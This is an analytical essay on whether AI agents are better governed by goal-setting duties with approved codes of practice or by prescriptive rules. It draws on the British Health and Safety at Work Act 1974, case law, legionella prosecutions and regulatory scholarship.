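# Goal-based codes of practice and prescriptive rules for governing autonomous AI

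## How approved codes of practice work in law

Goal-setting safety law states a result or a level of care and leaves the method to the firm. A prescriptive rule is a binding requirement that names the specific measure to take or act to avoid. An approved code of practice adds detail to goal-setting law. It is practical guidance that a regulator has approved under a statute, and a firm need not follow it, but failing to do so counts against it in court. Great Britain has regulated workplace safety this way since 1974, after a committee under Lord Robens concluded that the people who create risks should bear the main responsibility for controlling them. Australia and New Zealand have their own versions. Anyone who wants to regulate AI agents now faces the same choice between goals with codes and prescriptive rules. These agents are software that pursues a goal over many steps with little human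 supervision, and their abilities change within months.

### The general duties

Two sections of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* form the core of the British system. Under section 2, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees, "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty covers, among other things, machinery and systems of work, the handling of substances, training and supervision, and the condition of the workplace. Under section 3, an employer must conduct its undertaking (its business or other activity) so that it does not expose people it doesn't employ to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. These people can include customers, neighbours, care home residents and prisoners.

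Neither section specifies a machine, a temperature or an inspection interval. Section 2 does normally require an employer to write a safety policy, keep it up to date and bring it to its employees' notice. Otherwise, the duty holder, meaning the person or firm with the legal duty, largely decides how to meet it.

Failing to meet either duty is a crime. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, or because of a director's neglect, the director is guilty too. The offence is creating a risk of harm, as the Court of Appeal noted in *BUPA Care Homes (BNH) Limited v Regina* (2019), so a prosecutor can bring a case even if nobody has been injured.

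### What "reasonably practicable" means, and who must prove it

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the Act, and its standard reading comes from a 1949 civil case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, the underground passages along which miners moved. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary from a legal advice charity, an owner could escape liability for a breach only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid it. In his judgment, Lord Justice Asquith said the owner should weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner has a defence only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

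Suppose a safety valve costs £1,000 and would prevent £800 of harm, weighted by its probability. On an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, the firm would leave the valve out. Under Asquith's test, it must fit the valve, because £1,000 is not grossly more than £800. If the valve cost £100,000, the firm could probably leave it out. Asquith did not say what ratio counts as gross disproportion, so the firm has to judge for itself, and a court may later disagree.

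The precautions a firm must take also depend on how large the risk is to each group of people. Squibb Group, a demolition contractor, disturbed asbestos at a school in Waltham Forest in 2012, and a jury convicted it over the risk to its own employees but acquitted it over the risk to everyone else. The company appealed, arguing that the verdicts were inconsistent. According to Crimeline's *Squibb Group Limited [2019] EWCA Crim 227*, the Court of Appeal disagreed because the workers had faced much higher levels of asbestos than the school's staff and children, so the jury could reasonably expect more demanding precautions for the workers.

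Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 Supreme Court case under older factory legislation, objected to Asquith's gross disproportion test, according to the trade magazine SHP. But the test has survived in regulatory practice. Decker (2018) still used it to explain the standard in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a study for the British government's business department.

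In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Section 40 of the 1974 Act reverses part of that burden by requiring the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Harold Walker, an employment minister, refused to move the burden back to the prosecution. He answered, in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975), that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their statutory duty.

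In *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), the Court of Appeal reviewed who must prove what at trial. The prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed the duty and, under section 3, that its activity exposed someone to a risk. The defendant must then prove, on the balance of probability, that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The main reasons for this arrangement come from *R v Davies*, a 2003 appeal by the owner of a plant hire firm after a reversing digger crushed a subcontractor. The judges reasoned that a firm which chooses to enter a regulated activity accepts the controls that come with it, and that the firm has the relevant facts to hand. They added that if the prosecution had to disprove the defence, trials would focus on what the regulator thought the firm should have done, and in the most complicated cases only the defendant might have the necessary expertise.

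Defence lawyers in the 2021 case, which concerned the fatal scalding of a nursing home resident, argued that this let a jury convict while it still had a reasonable doubt, and that a judge could then send a director to prison for up to two years. They also pointed out that the regulator has ample powers to investigate, and that prosecutors prove dangerous driving without such help. The court held that the House of Lords had settled the matter by approving *Davies* in 2008, and did not address each point separately. The objection has some substance. The *Davies* judges accepted that section 40 encroached on the presumption of innocence, and they allowed it partly because the defendant did not face prison. That reason no longer held after Parliament raised the penalties in 2008.

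### How a code gains its status and what a court does with it

A duty this open leaves many firms unsure what to do, and codes supply the detail. Section 16 of the 1974 Act allows the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, to approve codes that give practical guidance on the general duties, on regulations made under the Act or on older safety statutes. HSE can write a code itself or approve all or part of one written by someone else, such as an industry body.

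Before approving a code, HSE must consult the government departments and other bodies it thinks appropriate, and any that the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, has directed it to consult. It then needs the Secretary of State's consent. After approving the code, HSE issues a written notice that identifies the code, the date approval takes effect and the legal provisions the code supports. Revising a code or withdrawing approval requires the same consultation, consent and notice. Section 16 does not require a vote in Parliament at any stage.

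Section 17 governs what happens when a firm departs from a code. Failure to observe a code does not of itself make anyone liable in civil or criminal proceedings. In a criminal trial, however, the code can be used as evidence if it was approved for the legal provision the defendant is accused of breaching and was in force at the time of the alleged offence. The court decides which parts of the code are relevant to that provision, and those parts are admissible. If the prosecution proves that the defendant failed to observe one of them, and that part bears on something the prosecution needs to establish, the court must take that thing as proved unless the defendant satisfies the court that it complied with the law on that point in some other way.

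On the wording of the statute, this presumption covers only matters that the prosecution has to prove. Under sections 2 and 3, reasonable practicability is not one of them, because section 40 puts the burden of proof on the accused. In a prosecution under these general duties, the presumption therefore mainly helps to establish that a risk existed. The code also serves as evidence, and a firm will struggle to argue that a precaution was not reasonably practicable when the regulator, with a minister's consent, has published it as the recommended method. The presumption matters more where a regulation imposes a duty without the words "reasonably practicable", since the prosecution then has to prove the whole breach.

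Section 17 contains no matching promise for a firm that follows the code, but the regulator gives one. HSE (2024) says that those who follow a code's advice will be doing enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. This is close to a safe harbour, a promise that whoever follows a stated method will count as having complied, but it applies only to those matters.

HSE adds that firms may use alternative methods, but lawyers tend to be more cautious. Howes Percival, a law firm, warns that an employer who departs from a code must prove that its own measures were just as effective, and that this is very hard to do. The statute is slightly less strict, since the defendant has to show that it complied with the underlying duty, not that its measures matched the code. But a firm that takes this advice will probably follow the code even if it has a better method.

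The presumption applies only in criminal proceedings. In injury claims, judges can still use a code to help interpret unclear regulations. In *Broadfield v Meyrick Estate Management*, the Court of Appeal quoted an earlier ruling that a trial judge had been wrong to refuse to consider a code for that purpose.

### Four layers of legal force

British safety law thus comes in four layers, shown here from the most binding to the least.

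| Layer | Who makes it | If a firm does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | Failure to discharge a general duty is an offence |
| Regulations | The Secretary of State, under section 15 | Breach is an offence |
| Approved code of practice | HSE or another body writes it; HSE approves it with the Secretary of State's consent | No liability for that alone, but the section 17 presumption applies in a criminal trial |
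| Guidance | HSE | No automatic legal effect |

Regulations can set goals or prescribe measures. They can also make a standard mandatory, and HSE's *Public documents* explains that failing to meet the standard then breaches the regulations. Without such a provision, a British or European technical standard generally has no legal effect of its own, and an industry code that HSE has not approved has no more force than guidance.

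Guidance matters more in practice than its place in the table suggests. HSE says that a firm which follows its guidance will normally be doing enough to comply with the law, and that inspectors may refer to it. In *The prosecution report*, HSE advises its staff to present evidence of what the defendant could reasonably have done, even though section 40 places the burden of proof on the defendant. That evidence can include HSE or industry guidance.

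HSE keeps the third layer small. There were 53 approved codes in 2011, according to Decker, who lists four conditions that a proposed code must meet:

1. Clear evidence shows that the problem is serious or common.
2. The law deals with that area of risk by setting goals, either through the general duties or through regulations.
3. One or more specific methods have a strong claim to be the right ones, and a code can describe them with authority.
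4. Without a code, the likely result would be a more prescriptive rule.

The third condition is perhaps the most demanding, because somebody must already know what works. The fourth shows that HSE regards a code as a substitute for a prescriptive rule, not as extra advice for an area it would otherwise leave unregulated.

### Where codes sit among other kinds of rule

"Goal-setting" and "prescriptive" are rough labels. Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a finer division in *Rule Design* (2024). He classifies rules by whether they fix the means (the actions a firm must take or avoid) or the ends (the results it must achieve or avoid), and by how broad they are. A narrow or "micro" rule deals with one contributor to the problem, while a broad or "macro" rule directs the firm's attention to the ultimate problem. These two distinctions produce four types, to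 which the table adds examples.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow (micro)** | Prescriptive regulation: check the water temperature every month | Performance-based regulation: keep a factory's emissions below a set limit |
| **Broad (macro)** | Management-based regulation: assess your own hazards, then write and run a plan to control them | General duty clauses: avoid the harm, by whatever method |

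Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act are imperfect examples of general duty clauses. Coglianese describes such clauses as penalising a firm after an accident, whereas the British duties apply as soon as a firm exposes someone to a risk. A duty to assess risks is an example of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to plan, document and run its own system for controlling risk.

An approved code can contain material of any of the four types, because the table sorts rules by content, while its legal force distinguishes a code from other rules. For example, an instruction to check a temperature every month is prescriptive in both a regulation and a code. A firm must follow the instruction if it is in a regulation, but if it is in a code, the firm may do something else as long as it can show that it met the duty.

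### A legionella prosecution

Legionella bacteria grow in poorly maintained water systems and cause Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia that people usually catch by breathing in contaminated mist. HSE first published its approved code on legionella, L8, in 1991, and provides more detailed guidance in HSG274.

Amey Community Limited managed the facilities at the prison HMP Lincoln, including its hot and cold water. Graham Butterworth, a 71-year-old prisoner, died on 5 December 2017 after contracting Legionnaires' disease. Days later, according to HSE's *Company failed to manage legionella risk as prisoner dies*, water samples from his cell and nearby shower blocks tested positive for legionella. Butterworth was not an Amey employee, so HSE prosecuted the company under section 3.

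In *Update from the HSE*, Rideout (2025), HSE's technical lead on legionella, compared Amey's conduct with the code (L8) and the guidance (HSG274). Under L8, a firm should have a written scheme for controlling the risk wherever exposure is reasonably foreseeable, and Amey had none when Butterworth died. HSG274 recommends monthly temperature checks, and Amey did none on his wing in October or November 2017. Amey had also failed to act fully on a 2016 risk assessment and had no up-to-date list of the little-used outlets and dead ends in the pipework where water stagnates.

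If Amey had contested the charge, HSE would have had to prove that the company's management of the water system exposed prisoners to a risk. The missing written scheme was a failure to observe L8, so under section 17 the court would have treated the matter it related to as proved unless Amey showed that it had met its duty some other way. That would have been difficult because two months of temperature readings were missing. Under section 40, Amey would also have had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Much of the work recommended in the 2016 assessment went ahead after the death, so it would have been hard to argue that this work was impracticable.

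Amey pleaded guilty, so no court had to rule on these points. The other legionella cases discussed here also ended in guilty pleas, so they show more about how codes affect sentences than about how the section 17 presumption works in a jury trial. Judges in England and Wales set the fine under a guideline that the Court of Appeal summarised in the BUPA case. They grade the firm's culpability and the seriousness and likelihood of the harm it risked, find a starting point based on its turnover, and then adjust for other factors. In Amey's case, the judge found medium culpability and a medium likelihood of fatal harm, and reduced a figure of £1.2 million to £900,000 for mitigation and then to £600,000 for the early plea. Lincoln Magistrates' Court imposed the fine on 3 December 2024, almost exactly seven years after Butterworth's death.

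A code can count against a firm at sentencing too. When the Crown Court sentenced the manufacturer Faltec for legionella offences, it put the company's culpability at the top end of medium. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019), one relevant fact was that an approved code had identified the danger from dead ends in pipework.

A company can receive a large fine even if nobody falls ill. HSE's *Residents put at risk of deadly disease as company fined £900k* describes how Sanctuary Housing Association wrote to sheltered housing residents about contaminated water without warning them against using their showers. No resident developed the disease, but Sanctuary had not followed L8's recommendation to appoint a trained and competent person to oversee the risk, and its risk assessment was inadequate. The judge found high culpability, and the fine was 50% larger than Amey's, partly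 because Sanctuary is a very large organisation.

### AI agents, developers and deployers

An AI agent, or agentic system, is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts with little human supervision through tools such as a web browser, a company's email or its payment system. This definition excludes chatbots that only answer questions. The developer is the firm that builds an AI model or system, and the deployer is the firm that uses it. One firm can be both, and a law could make either the duty holder.

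## The case for goals supported by codes

Most defences of goals and codes still draw on the work of a committee led from 1970 to 1972 by Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who chaired the National Coal Board. Its reasoning has spread well beyond factory safety. Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, sent the full Robens report to a Queensland parliamentary committee investigating wage theft, after telling it that inspection alone could not fix a problem spread over so many workplaces.

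### Too much law

When the Robens committee sat, about 1,000 people a year died at work in Britain and about half a million were injured. The rate of fatal accidents in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But the annual figures within the 1960s showed no clear trend, and the committee suspected that the traditional approach had reached a plateau.

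That approach was to write detailed rules, often after a disaster. By 1972 it had produced nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 statutory instruments (rules that ministers make under an Act) beneath them. The committee's first criticism was that "there is too much law". It argued that people who live under that many rules come to see safety as something that outsiders impose and inspectors look after. The committee called this attitude apathy and considered it the most important single cause of accidents. It wanted to move the main responsibility to "those who create the risks and those who work with them", which meant workers as well as employers.

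The committee also found that the rules went out of date. Regulations from 1902 and 1903 still governed the making of felt hats and the cutting of files by hand, and a set from 1921 dealt with a lead-making process no longer in use. The rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical industry. Such rules were slow to replace because, in the years before the report, new regulations had taken an average of five years to get from first draft to final form, and one had taken fifteen.

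Many accidents also had little to do with any rule. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 involved a clear breach of regulations. The inspectors thought that further regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. The survey supports the claim that adding more rules of the same kind would achieve little. It does not prove that the old rules had failed, because it could not count the accidents they prevented. The Chief Inspector of Factories wrote in his report for 1969 that industry now prevented a very large number of the accidents that physical safeguards could stop.

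### Why Robens preferred codes

The committee wanted firms to have general duties, with codes of practice providing most of the detail. Ministers would make a new regulation only after they had fully explored a code and found it inadequate. A regulator can introduce and revise a code more easily than a regulation. A code can also describe good practice instead of a legal minimum, and it is less likely to block a new method. The committee admitted that Parliament does not scrutinise codes and that nobody can enforce them directly.

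The committee also admitted that regulations sometimes work very well. New rules on power presses, machines on which operators often lost fingers or hands, came into force in 1965. Reported accidents at the presses they covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee could not demonstrate cause and effect, but it accepted these figures as strong evidence for regulation in the right circumstances.

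To choose between a regulation and a code, the committee suggested asking whether anyone can precisely describe the problem and the remedy, and whether either is likely to change in the foreseeable future. A regulation suits a power press because the machine and its guard are both well understood. By the committee's reasoning, a code is better where the problem or the remedy is still changing. The committee also asked whether a satisfactory code already existed or somebody could write one quickly. This matters a good deal for a new technology, because a code, like a regulation, needs an author who knows what works.

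Some people the committee consulted feared that codes would mean weaker control. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), a fiftieth-anniversary study of the report, collects the objections of the time. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, did not want to exchange specific requirements for a general duty of care, and Lady Summerskill, a Labour peer, predicted that the proposals would delight every irresponsible employer. The committee replied that it was "not advocating a slacker approach". If industry dealt with more of its own problems, inspectors could concentrate on the serious ones. Inspectors would also be able to issue improvement notices, a new way to order a firm to put something right without prosecuting it. They could take an approved code into account when issuing a notice, and the code would be admissible as evidence if the firm appealed to a tribunal.

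The 1974 Act gave codes more force than this, because section 17 attaches a presumption to them in criminal trials. Parliament met part of the objection about enforcement this way. Many critics had also accepted the argument by then. Ashton records that the TUC and the main employers' body, the Confederation of British Industry, wrote jointly to the employment secretary after the report came out, urging him to legislate as soon as possible. In a parliamentary debate on the report, recorded in Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work*, one speaker thought the report would leave few readers doubting that Britain had too much safety law.

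### Forty years on

Later defenders make much the same case from experience. In the British Safety Council's *How Robens super charged the safety system*, Lawrence Waterman says the change made the system "more flexible and fleet of foot". He says fines became rarer, but employers became less complacent and stopped waiting for an inspector to visit.

In 2011 the government asked Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor, to look for ways of cutting the burden of safety law on business. In the most thorough official review, *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, Löfstedt (2011) found no case for radical change and judged the requirements "broadly fit for purpose". He wrote that those who create risks are best placed to decide how to control them, and that the law lets them do so in proportion to the risk. More than 250 organisations and individuals sent him evidence, and those who commented on the words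 "so far as is reasonably practicable" overwhelmingly wanted to keep them.

His numbers also give a rough idea of how much the reform reduced the amount of law. Britain had nearly 500 instruments in 1972 and still had 367 sets of health and safety regulations in 1994, twenty years after the Act. By 2011 HSE was responsible for about 200 sets. These counts do not include exactly the same things, but they suggest that goal-setting law replaced the old rules slowly. New rules also kept arriving, some after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 and many from the European Union. One study that Löfstedt cites traced 41 of the 65 new regulations introduced from 1997 to 2009 to the EU.

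Löfstedt's verdict shows that the people who live with the system, including unions and businesses, largely accept it. It cannot show that goals and codes save more lives than a rulebook would have, because he found few studies that soundly measured the regulations' effect. He also concluded that the bigger problem lay in how people interpreted and applied the law, with firms paying for long documents about trivial risks. A supporter of goals can take this to mean that the law is not at fault. A sceptic will answer that firms misread the duty because it is open-ended, and Löfstedt did report general confusion about what "reasonably practicable" means in practice.

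### When goals should work, in theory

Legal scholars have since tried to say more precisely when this kind of law succeeds. Julia Black, then at the London School of Economics, studied principles-based regulation, in which a regulator relies more on broad standards of conduct than on detailed rules. In British financial regulation, the leading example, firms had to treat their customers fairly, and managers had to work out what fairness required of each product and sales script. The attraction of such a standard is that a firm cannot satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose, as it can with a detailed rule.

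Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) defends the approach but also sets out the conditions it needs to work. Broad principles let firms choose their own methods, but an anxious firm may copy its competitors or do whatever the regulator's last informal statement seemed to favour. Principles need enforcement to be credible, but firms will demand detailed rules again if the regulator punishes them for reasonable readings that it later rejects. Firms also need managers who can turn principles into procedures, and the work can overwhelm them. Above all, the approach depends on trust. Regulators must believe that firms are trying to meet the purpose of the law, and firms must believe that the regulator will judge them predictably. Black argues that principles are supposed to create this trust but do not work well until it exists.

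*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer, distinguishes three points at which a regulator can intervene. The regulator can tell a firm what equipment or method to use, measure the harm that results, or require the firm to plan its own controls. Food safety law often uses the third approach, called management-based regulation. A food manufacturer must identify the steps at which contamination could enter, set limits for each step, such as a cooking temperature, and monitor them.

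If firms are much alike, a regulator can find one good method and prescribe it to all of them. If the harm is easy to measure, the regulator can set a limit and let each firm choose how to meet it. Management-based regulation is most useful where firms vary and the harm is hard to measure, because each firm knows its own operations far better than any official could. The regulator still has to tell serious planning from paperwork, and nobody can define good management precisely. Coglianese and Lazer therefore expected this approach to need closer involvement by the regulator than ordinary rules do.

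Black's condition and theirs share a point that defenders of goals sometimes miss. A law that leaves the method to the firm saves the state little effort, because the state spends less time writing rules but more time judging what firms have done.

### Principles first for frontier AI

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of this argument as it applies to AI in *From Principles to Rules*, a chapter for an Oxford University Press handbook. They deal with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. They use "principles" to mean goal-setting law, such as a duty to make systems "safe and secure", and "rules" to mean prescription, such as a duty to test a system according to a named protocol.

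They recommend that policymakers do three things at the outset:

1. Require developers to follow high-level principles for safe development and deployment, with rules only for the requirements that are ready for them.
2. Make sure that regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers comply.
3. Build up the regulators' own capacity urgently.

Schuett and colleagues expect the law to become more prescriptive as practice matures. American nuclear regulators went the other way, starting with specific requirements and moving towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome without preventing serious accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. But Schuett and colleagues point out that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, because the American military had developed the technology, whereas AI companies know more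 than their regulators.

They also reject the idea of choosing one level of detail for a whole body of law. They take each requirement separately and ask two sets of questions about it. One set fixes how specific the requirement should be at most:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- How far do the firms' interests match the public's?

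The other set is for deciding whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should write the detail. It covers each body's expertise and information, how often the text will need updating and how hard that is, whether the body's interests fit the law's purpose, and whether somebody above it can check its work.

Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper, and the answers differ widely. One practice is a responsible capability scaling policy, in which a developer names the dangerous abilities that would call for extra protection, promises to test its models for them, says what protection it would add, and commits to pause if it cannot add it. For this practice, the law should stay abstract, because experts disagree about which safeguards match which abilities, and tests for dangerous abilities have no settled method.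 Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies all know too little to write the detail, and any of them might update it too slowly. A regulator should therefore begin by supervising the policies that developers write for themselves. Even so, the law could be at least as specific as the commitments that 16 AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

For reporting, by contrast, Schuett and colleagues would have regulators draft quite specific rules, because governments know fairly well what they need to learn about a system and many developers already publish model cards (short documents that describe a model and its limits). Developers also have a commercial reason to say as little as possible.

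For tests of dangerous abilities, they advise even standards bodies to stay abstract for now. An approved code would face the same difficulty, because HSE approves one only when there is a strong case that particular methods are right. Until someone has such a method, a code can't be useful, and the argument for principles supports only a general duty with close supervision.

### The seven assumptions

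Schuett and colleagues state the seven assumptions their advice depends on, and accept that anyone who rejects them might reasonably prefer more rules. The table lists the assumptions and the status of each.

| | Assumption | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| A | The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change rapidly | Holds: the abilities of AI agents still change within months |
| B | Many safety practices are still new | Holds in part: some practices, such as reporting software flaws, were already well established in 2024 |
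| C | Developers are best placed to invent better safety practices | Disputed, especially for security |
| D | Developers' incentives do not match the public interest | Holds, but also supports the case for rules |
| E | Regulators have limited expertise and access to information | Holds in part: governments have set up institutes to narrow the gap |
| F | Regulators are better at assessing company practices than at writing detailed rules | Disputed, because assessment also takes expertise |
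| G | Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | Plausible for the largest developers, doubtful for small firms |

The assumption that practices are new (B) will weaken over time, as the plan allows. The European Union has since produced a code of practice for general-purpose AI, so some of the detail now exists in writing. The plan's weak point is its timetable. Schuett and colleagues say that rules should follow as practice matures, but a developer that prefers flexibility has a reason to keep arguing that practice is not yet mature enough.

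Schuett and colleagues' own discussion of security casts doubt on the claim that developers are the best innovators (C). To stop thieves from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, a developer may have to withstand a foreign intelligence service. Schuett and colleagues say national security agencies know more about such attackers than many people in the industry do. They therefore favour a moderate level of detail for security rules and think regulators could provide it with the agencies' help. Developers do know more about how their own models behave, but not about everything needed to keep those models safe.

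The most serious tension is between developers' incentives (D), regulators' ignorance (E) and regulators' supposed skill at assessment (F). If developers' interests differ from the public's, they may choose the cheapest reading of a broad duty, and the regulator expected to notice lacks both the expertise and the information. Schuett and colleagues would answer that it is easier to judge a safety plan than to write one, much as an examiner can mark an essay without being able to write a better one. That is often true, but an examiner has to know the subject, and AI developers also hold much of the evidence. The proposal therefore depends on the close oversight and rapid hiring that Schuett and colleagues call for. A government that adopted the principles but postponed the hiring would give developers the flexibility they like without enough oversight of how they use it.

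The claim that firms can live with uncertainty (G) applies to frontier developers. By definition there are only a handful of them, and they can afford lawyers and safety teams. An accountancy practice that deploys an agent to handle its clients' email is in a different position, and Schuett and colleagues do not claim that their argument covers it.

### What the position predicts

If the argument for goals and codes is right, the enforcement record should show that regulators can use a general duty to act against dangers that rule-writers did not foresee, and that they spend less time on trivial breaches. Each contested case will cost more, because someone has to establish what the firm should have done, but codes and improvement notices should keep most disputes out of court. It would count against the argument if regulators prosecuted only after a death, or could not judge a firm's methods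 without the firm's help.

The prediction about updating is easier to check. If it is right, a general duty will need little revision, and regulators will revise codes much faster than the five years that regulations took before 1972. They can do so because approving a code involves no vote in Parliament, but they may not always do it. Löfstedt had already found some codes out of date by 2011.

The theory predicts that a good code will spell out most of what a goal requires, so that a small firm without a safety specialist can follow it. The Robens committee relied on something like this when it called routine visits by highly qualified inspectors to very small, low-hazard firms a misuse of skilled people. But Ashton notes that the good practice the committee admired came mostly from large organisations, including Esso and the British Steel Corporation. A small firm has to learn that the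 code exists, understand it and apply it with few visits from anyone who could correct a mistake.

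## The case for prescriptive rules

A small firm that struggles to find and interpret a code might prefer a plain instruction, such as "fit this guard", "check the water every month" or "don't sell this product". Lawyers and economists who support prescriptive rules argue that it often costs less for a government to settle a question once than for thousands of firms to settle it separately. Critics of business add that a firm that profits from a risk should not decide how much of it to remove.

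### Diver's three tests

Much of the debate starts from an article by Colin Diver, a law professor at Boston University. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), proposed three tests of a well-written rule:

1. It is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that everyone it applies to shares.
2. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real case without too much difficulty or effort.
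3. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour that the rule-maker wanted.

Diver compared three ways of telling airline pilots when to retire. The age limit was the real American rule at the time.

| Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if they... | Transparent? | Accessible? | Congruent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| have reached their sixtieth birthday | Yes | Yes | Poorly: it grounds many safe pilots and may miss some unsafe ones |
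| pose an unreasonable risk of an accident | No | Less than it seems, because judging the risk takes work | In intention, but people will read it differently |
| fall into a listed combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on | Yes | No | Perhaps very well |

No wording does well on all three tests, even with exceptions. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 would be vague, while one for pilots over 60 who can run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear but have little to do with flying.

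Diver therefore argued that a rule-maker should compare wordings by how many people will comply, how often the rule will catch the wrong cases or miss the right ones, and how much it will cost to write and apply. Diver distrusted general answers but identified some conditions that favour precision. Clear rules are especially valuable against harmful conduct that is easy to hide, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, because people are less likely to try to evade a rule that officials can easily enforce. They also help a regulator that handles many cases or relies on a large, scattered staff of inspectors. Workplace safety was one of Diver's examples, although the Robens committee had wanted less detailed law there.

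Diver also explained why lawmakers might choose a broad duty for poor reasons. Vague wording becomes more attractive as more people have to agree on a text and as their values differ more. Somebody still has to settle the disagreement later, often with fewer people involved. In Britain the detail may end up in an approved code, on which Parliament does not vote.

### What a rule costs

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, developed the economic argument in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In this literature, a "standard" is a broad legal test, much like a goal, and not a technical standard. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, the government does most of that work before anyone acts. With a standard, each firm has to pay for advice to find out, and some will guess instead. A court may then have to work it out again after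 an accident. A rule therefore costs more to write than a standard, but less each time someone has to interpret it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs £2 million to draft and saves each firm £200 in legal advice. The rule pays for itself if it applies to more than 10,000 firms.

Now suppose the technology changes so quickly that the government has to write a new version of the rules every year for five years, at £2 million each. The result depends on how often firms would have needed advice under a goal-based code.

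| Invented case, over five years | Total drafting cost | Total saving per firm | Rule pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version of the rule; under a goal, firms would need advice once | £2 million | £200 | 10,000 firms |
| Five versions; under a goal, firms would still need advice only once | £10 million | £200 | 50,000 firms |
| Five versions; under a goal, firms would need new advice every year | £10 million | £1,000 | 10,000 firms |
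| As above, but each firm spends £50 studying each of the four revisions | £10 million | £800 | 12,500 firms |

Rapid change thus makes rules a much worse choice only if advice about the goal stays useful for longer than the rule does. That may be true of a factory staircase, but it is less likely for AI agents, because advice on what counts as reasonable care will also go out of date when the agents gain new abilities. The calculation assumes that the government revises the rule on time. If it doesn't, firms may spend money on precautions that no longer work.

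The number of firms matters more. Suppose ten developers build the most capable agents and 100,000 firms deploy them. If a rule for developers costs £2 million to produce, it must save each developer £200,000 in advice to cover that cost. A rule for deployers at the same cost would save £20 million in total if it saved each firm only £200. Such a rule might forbid agents from making payments above £500 without a person's approval. On these numbers, a government should write detailed instructions for deployers and deal with developers individually.

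This calculation leaves out the harm that a rule prevents. If a clear rule stops one developer from causing a £100 million accident, it's worth spending £2 million to write, even if it applies to nobody else. The calculation also doesn't show that the detail has to be binding. An approved code might cost about as much to write, and HSE's promise to firms that follow one would spare them from paying for much of the same advice. Supporters of a binding rule also have to show that firms would misuse the freedom to depart from a code.

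### Who should decide

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer considered the arguments from certainty and predictability often overstated, and valued rules largely as a way to allocate power. A prescriptive rule gives its writer more of the choice of precautions, which a goal leaves largely to the firm.

Early critics of the Robens committee thought it had given firms too much of this power. The committee believed that employers and workers had more in common on safety than on most other matters, and it blamed apathy for many accidents. Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong, in *Safety or Profit* (1973), instead blamed the pressure to keep production going. A worker who reaches into a running machine may care about safety but know that the foreman wants the line to keep moving. If the critics are right, better attitudes will not remove the danger as long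 as stopping the line costs the firm money.

The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte renewed this criticism in *A Deadly Consensus* (2010), more than thirty years after the Act came into force. They examined a twelve-year period that included the first eleven years of the Labour government elected in 1997, and found a "virtual collapse of formal enforcement", which they attributed to political pressure and shrinking resources. They also blamed academic theories that favoured cooperation with firms, because governments keen to reduce the burden on business could easily use those theories as an excuse for doing less. They thought the 1974 Act rested on the same assumption of a common interest that the early critics had attacked.

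Tombs and Whyte also questioned the figures people use to judge the system, calculating that HSE's headline count left out more than 80% of officially recorded work-related deaths. This matters especially for goal-setting law, because its defenders ask the public to judge firms by results.

Defenders of the Act reply that it does more than ask firms to behave well, because goal-setting law is still criminal law, as Amey's fine under a general duty showed. Criminal liability does not help if the regulator rarely prosecutes, but a prescriptive rulebook would also achieve little without inspectors. Some critics of self-regulation accept this. *Don't base policy on deadly lies* (2010), from the workers' safety magazine *Hazards*, named credible inspection and enforcement, and worker participation with active trade unions, as by far the most effective methods. It also defended compulsory risk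 assessments, which leave a firm to examine its own hazards.

Prescriptive rules also leave gaps. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) reports that the older British law left some 5 to 8 million workers unprotected. A general duty covers even workplaces that lawmakers did not think to list.

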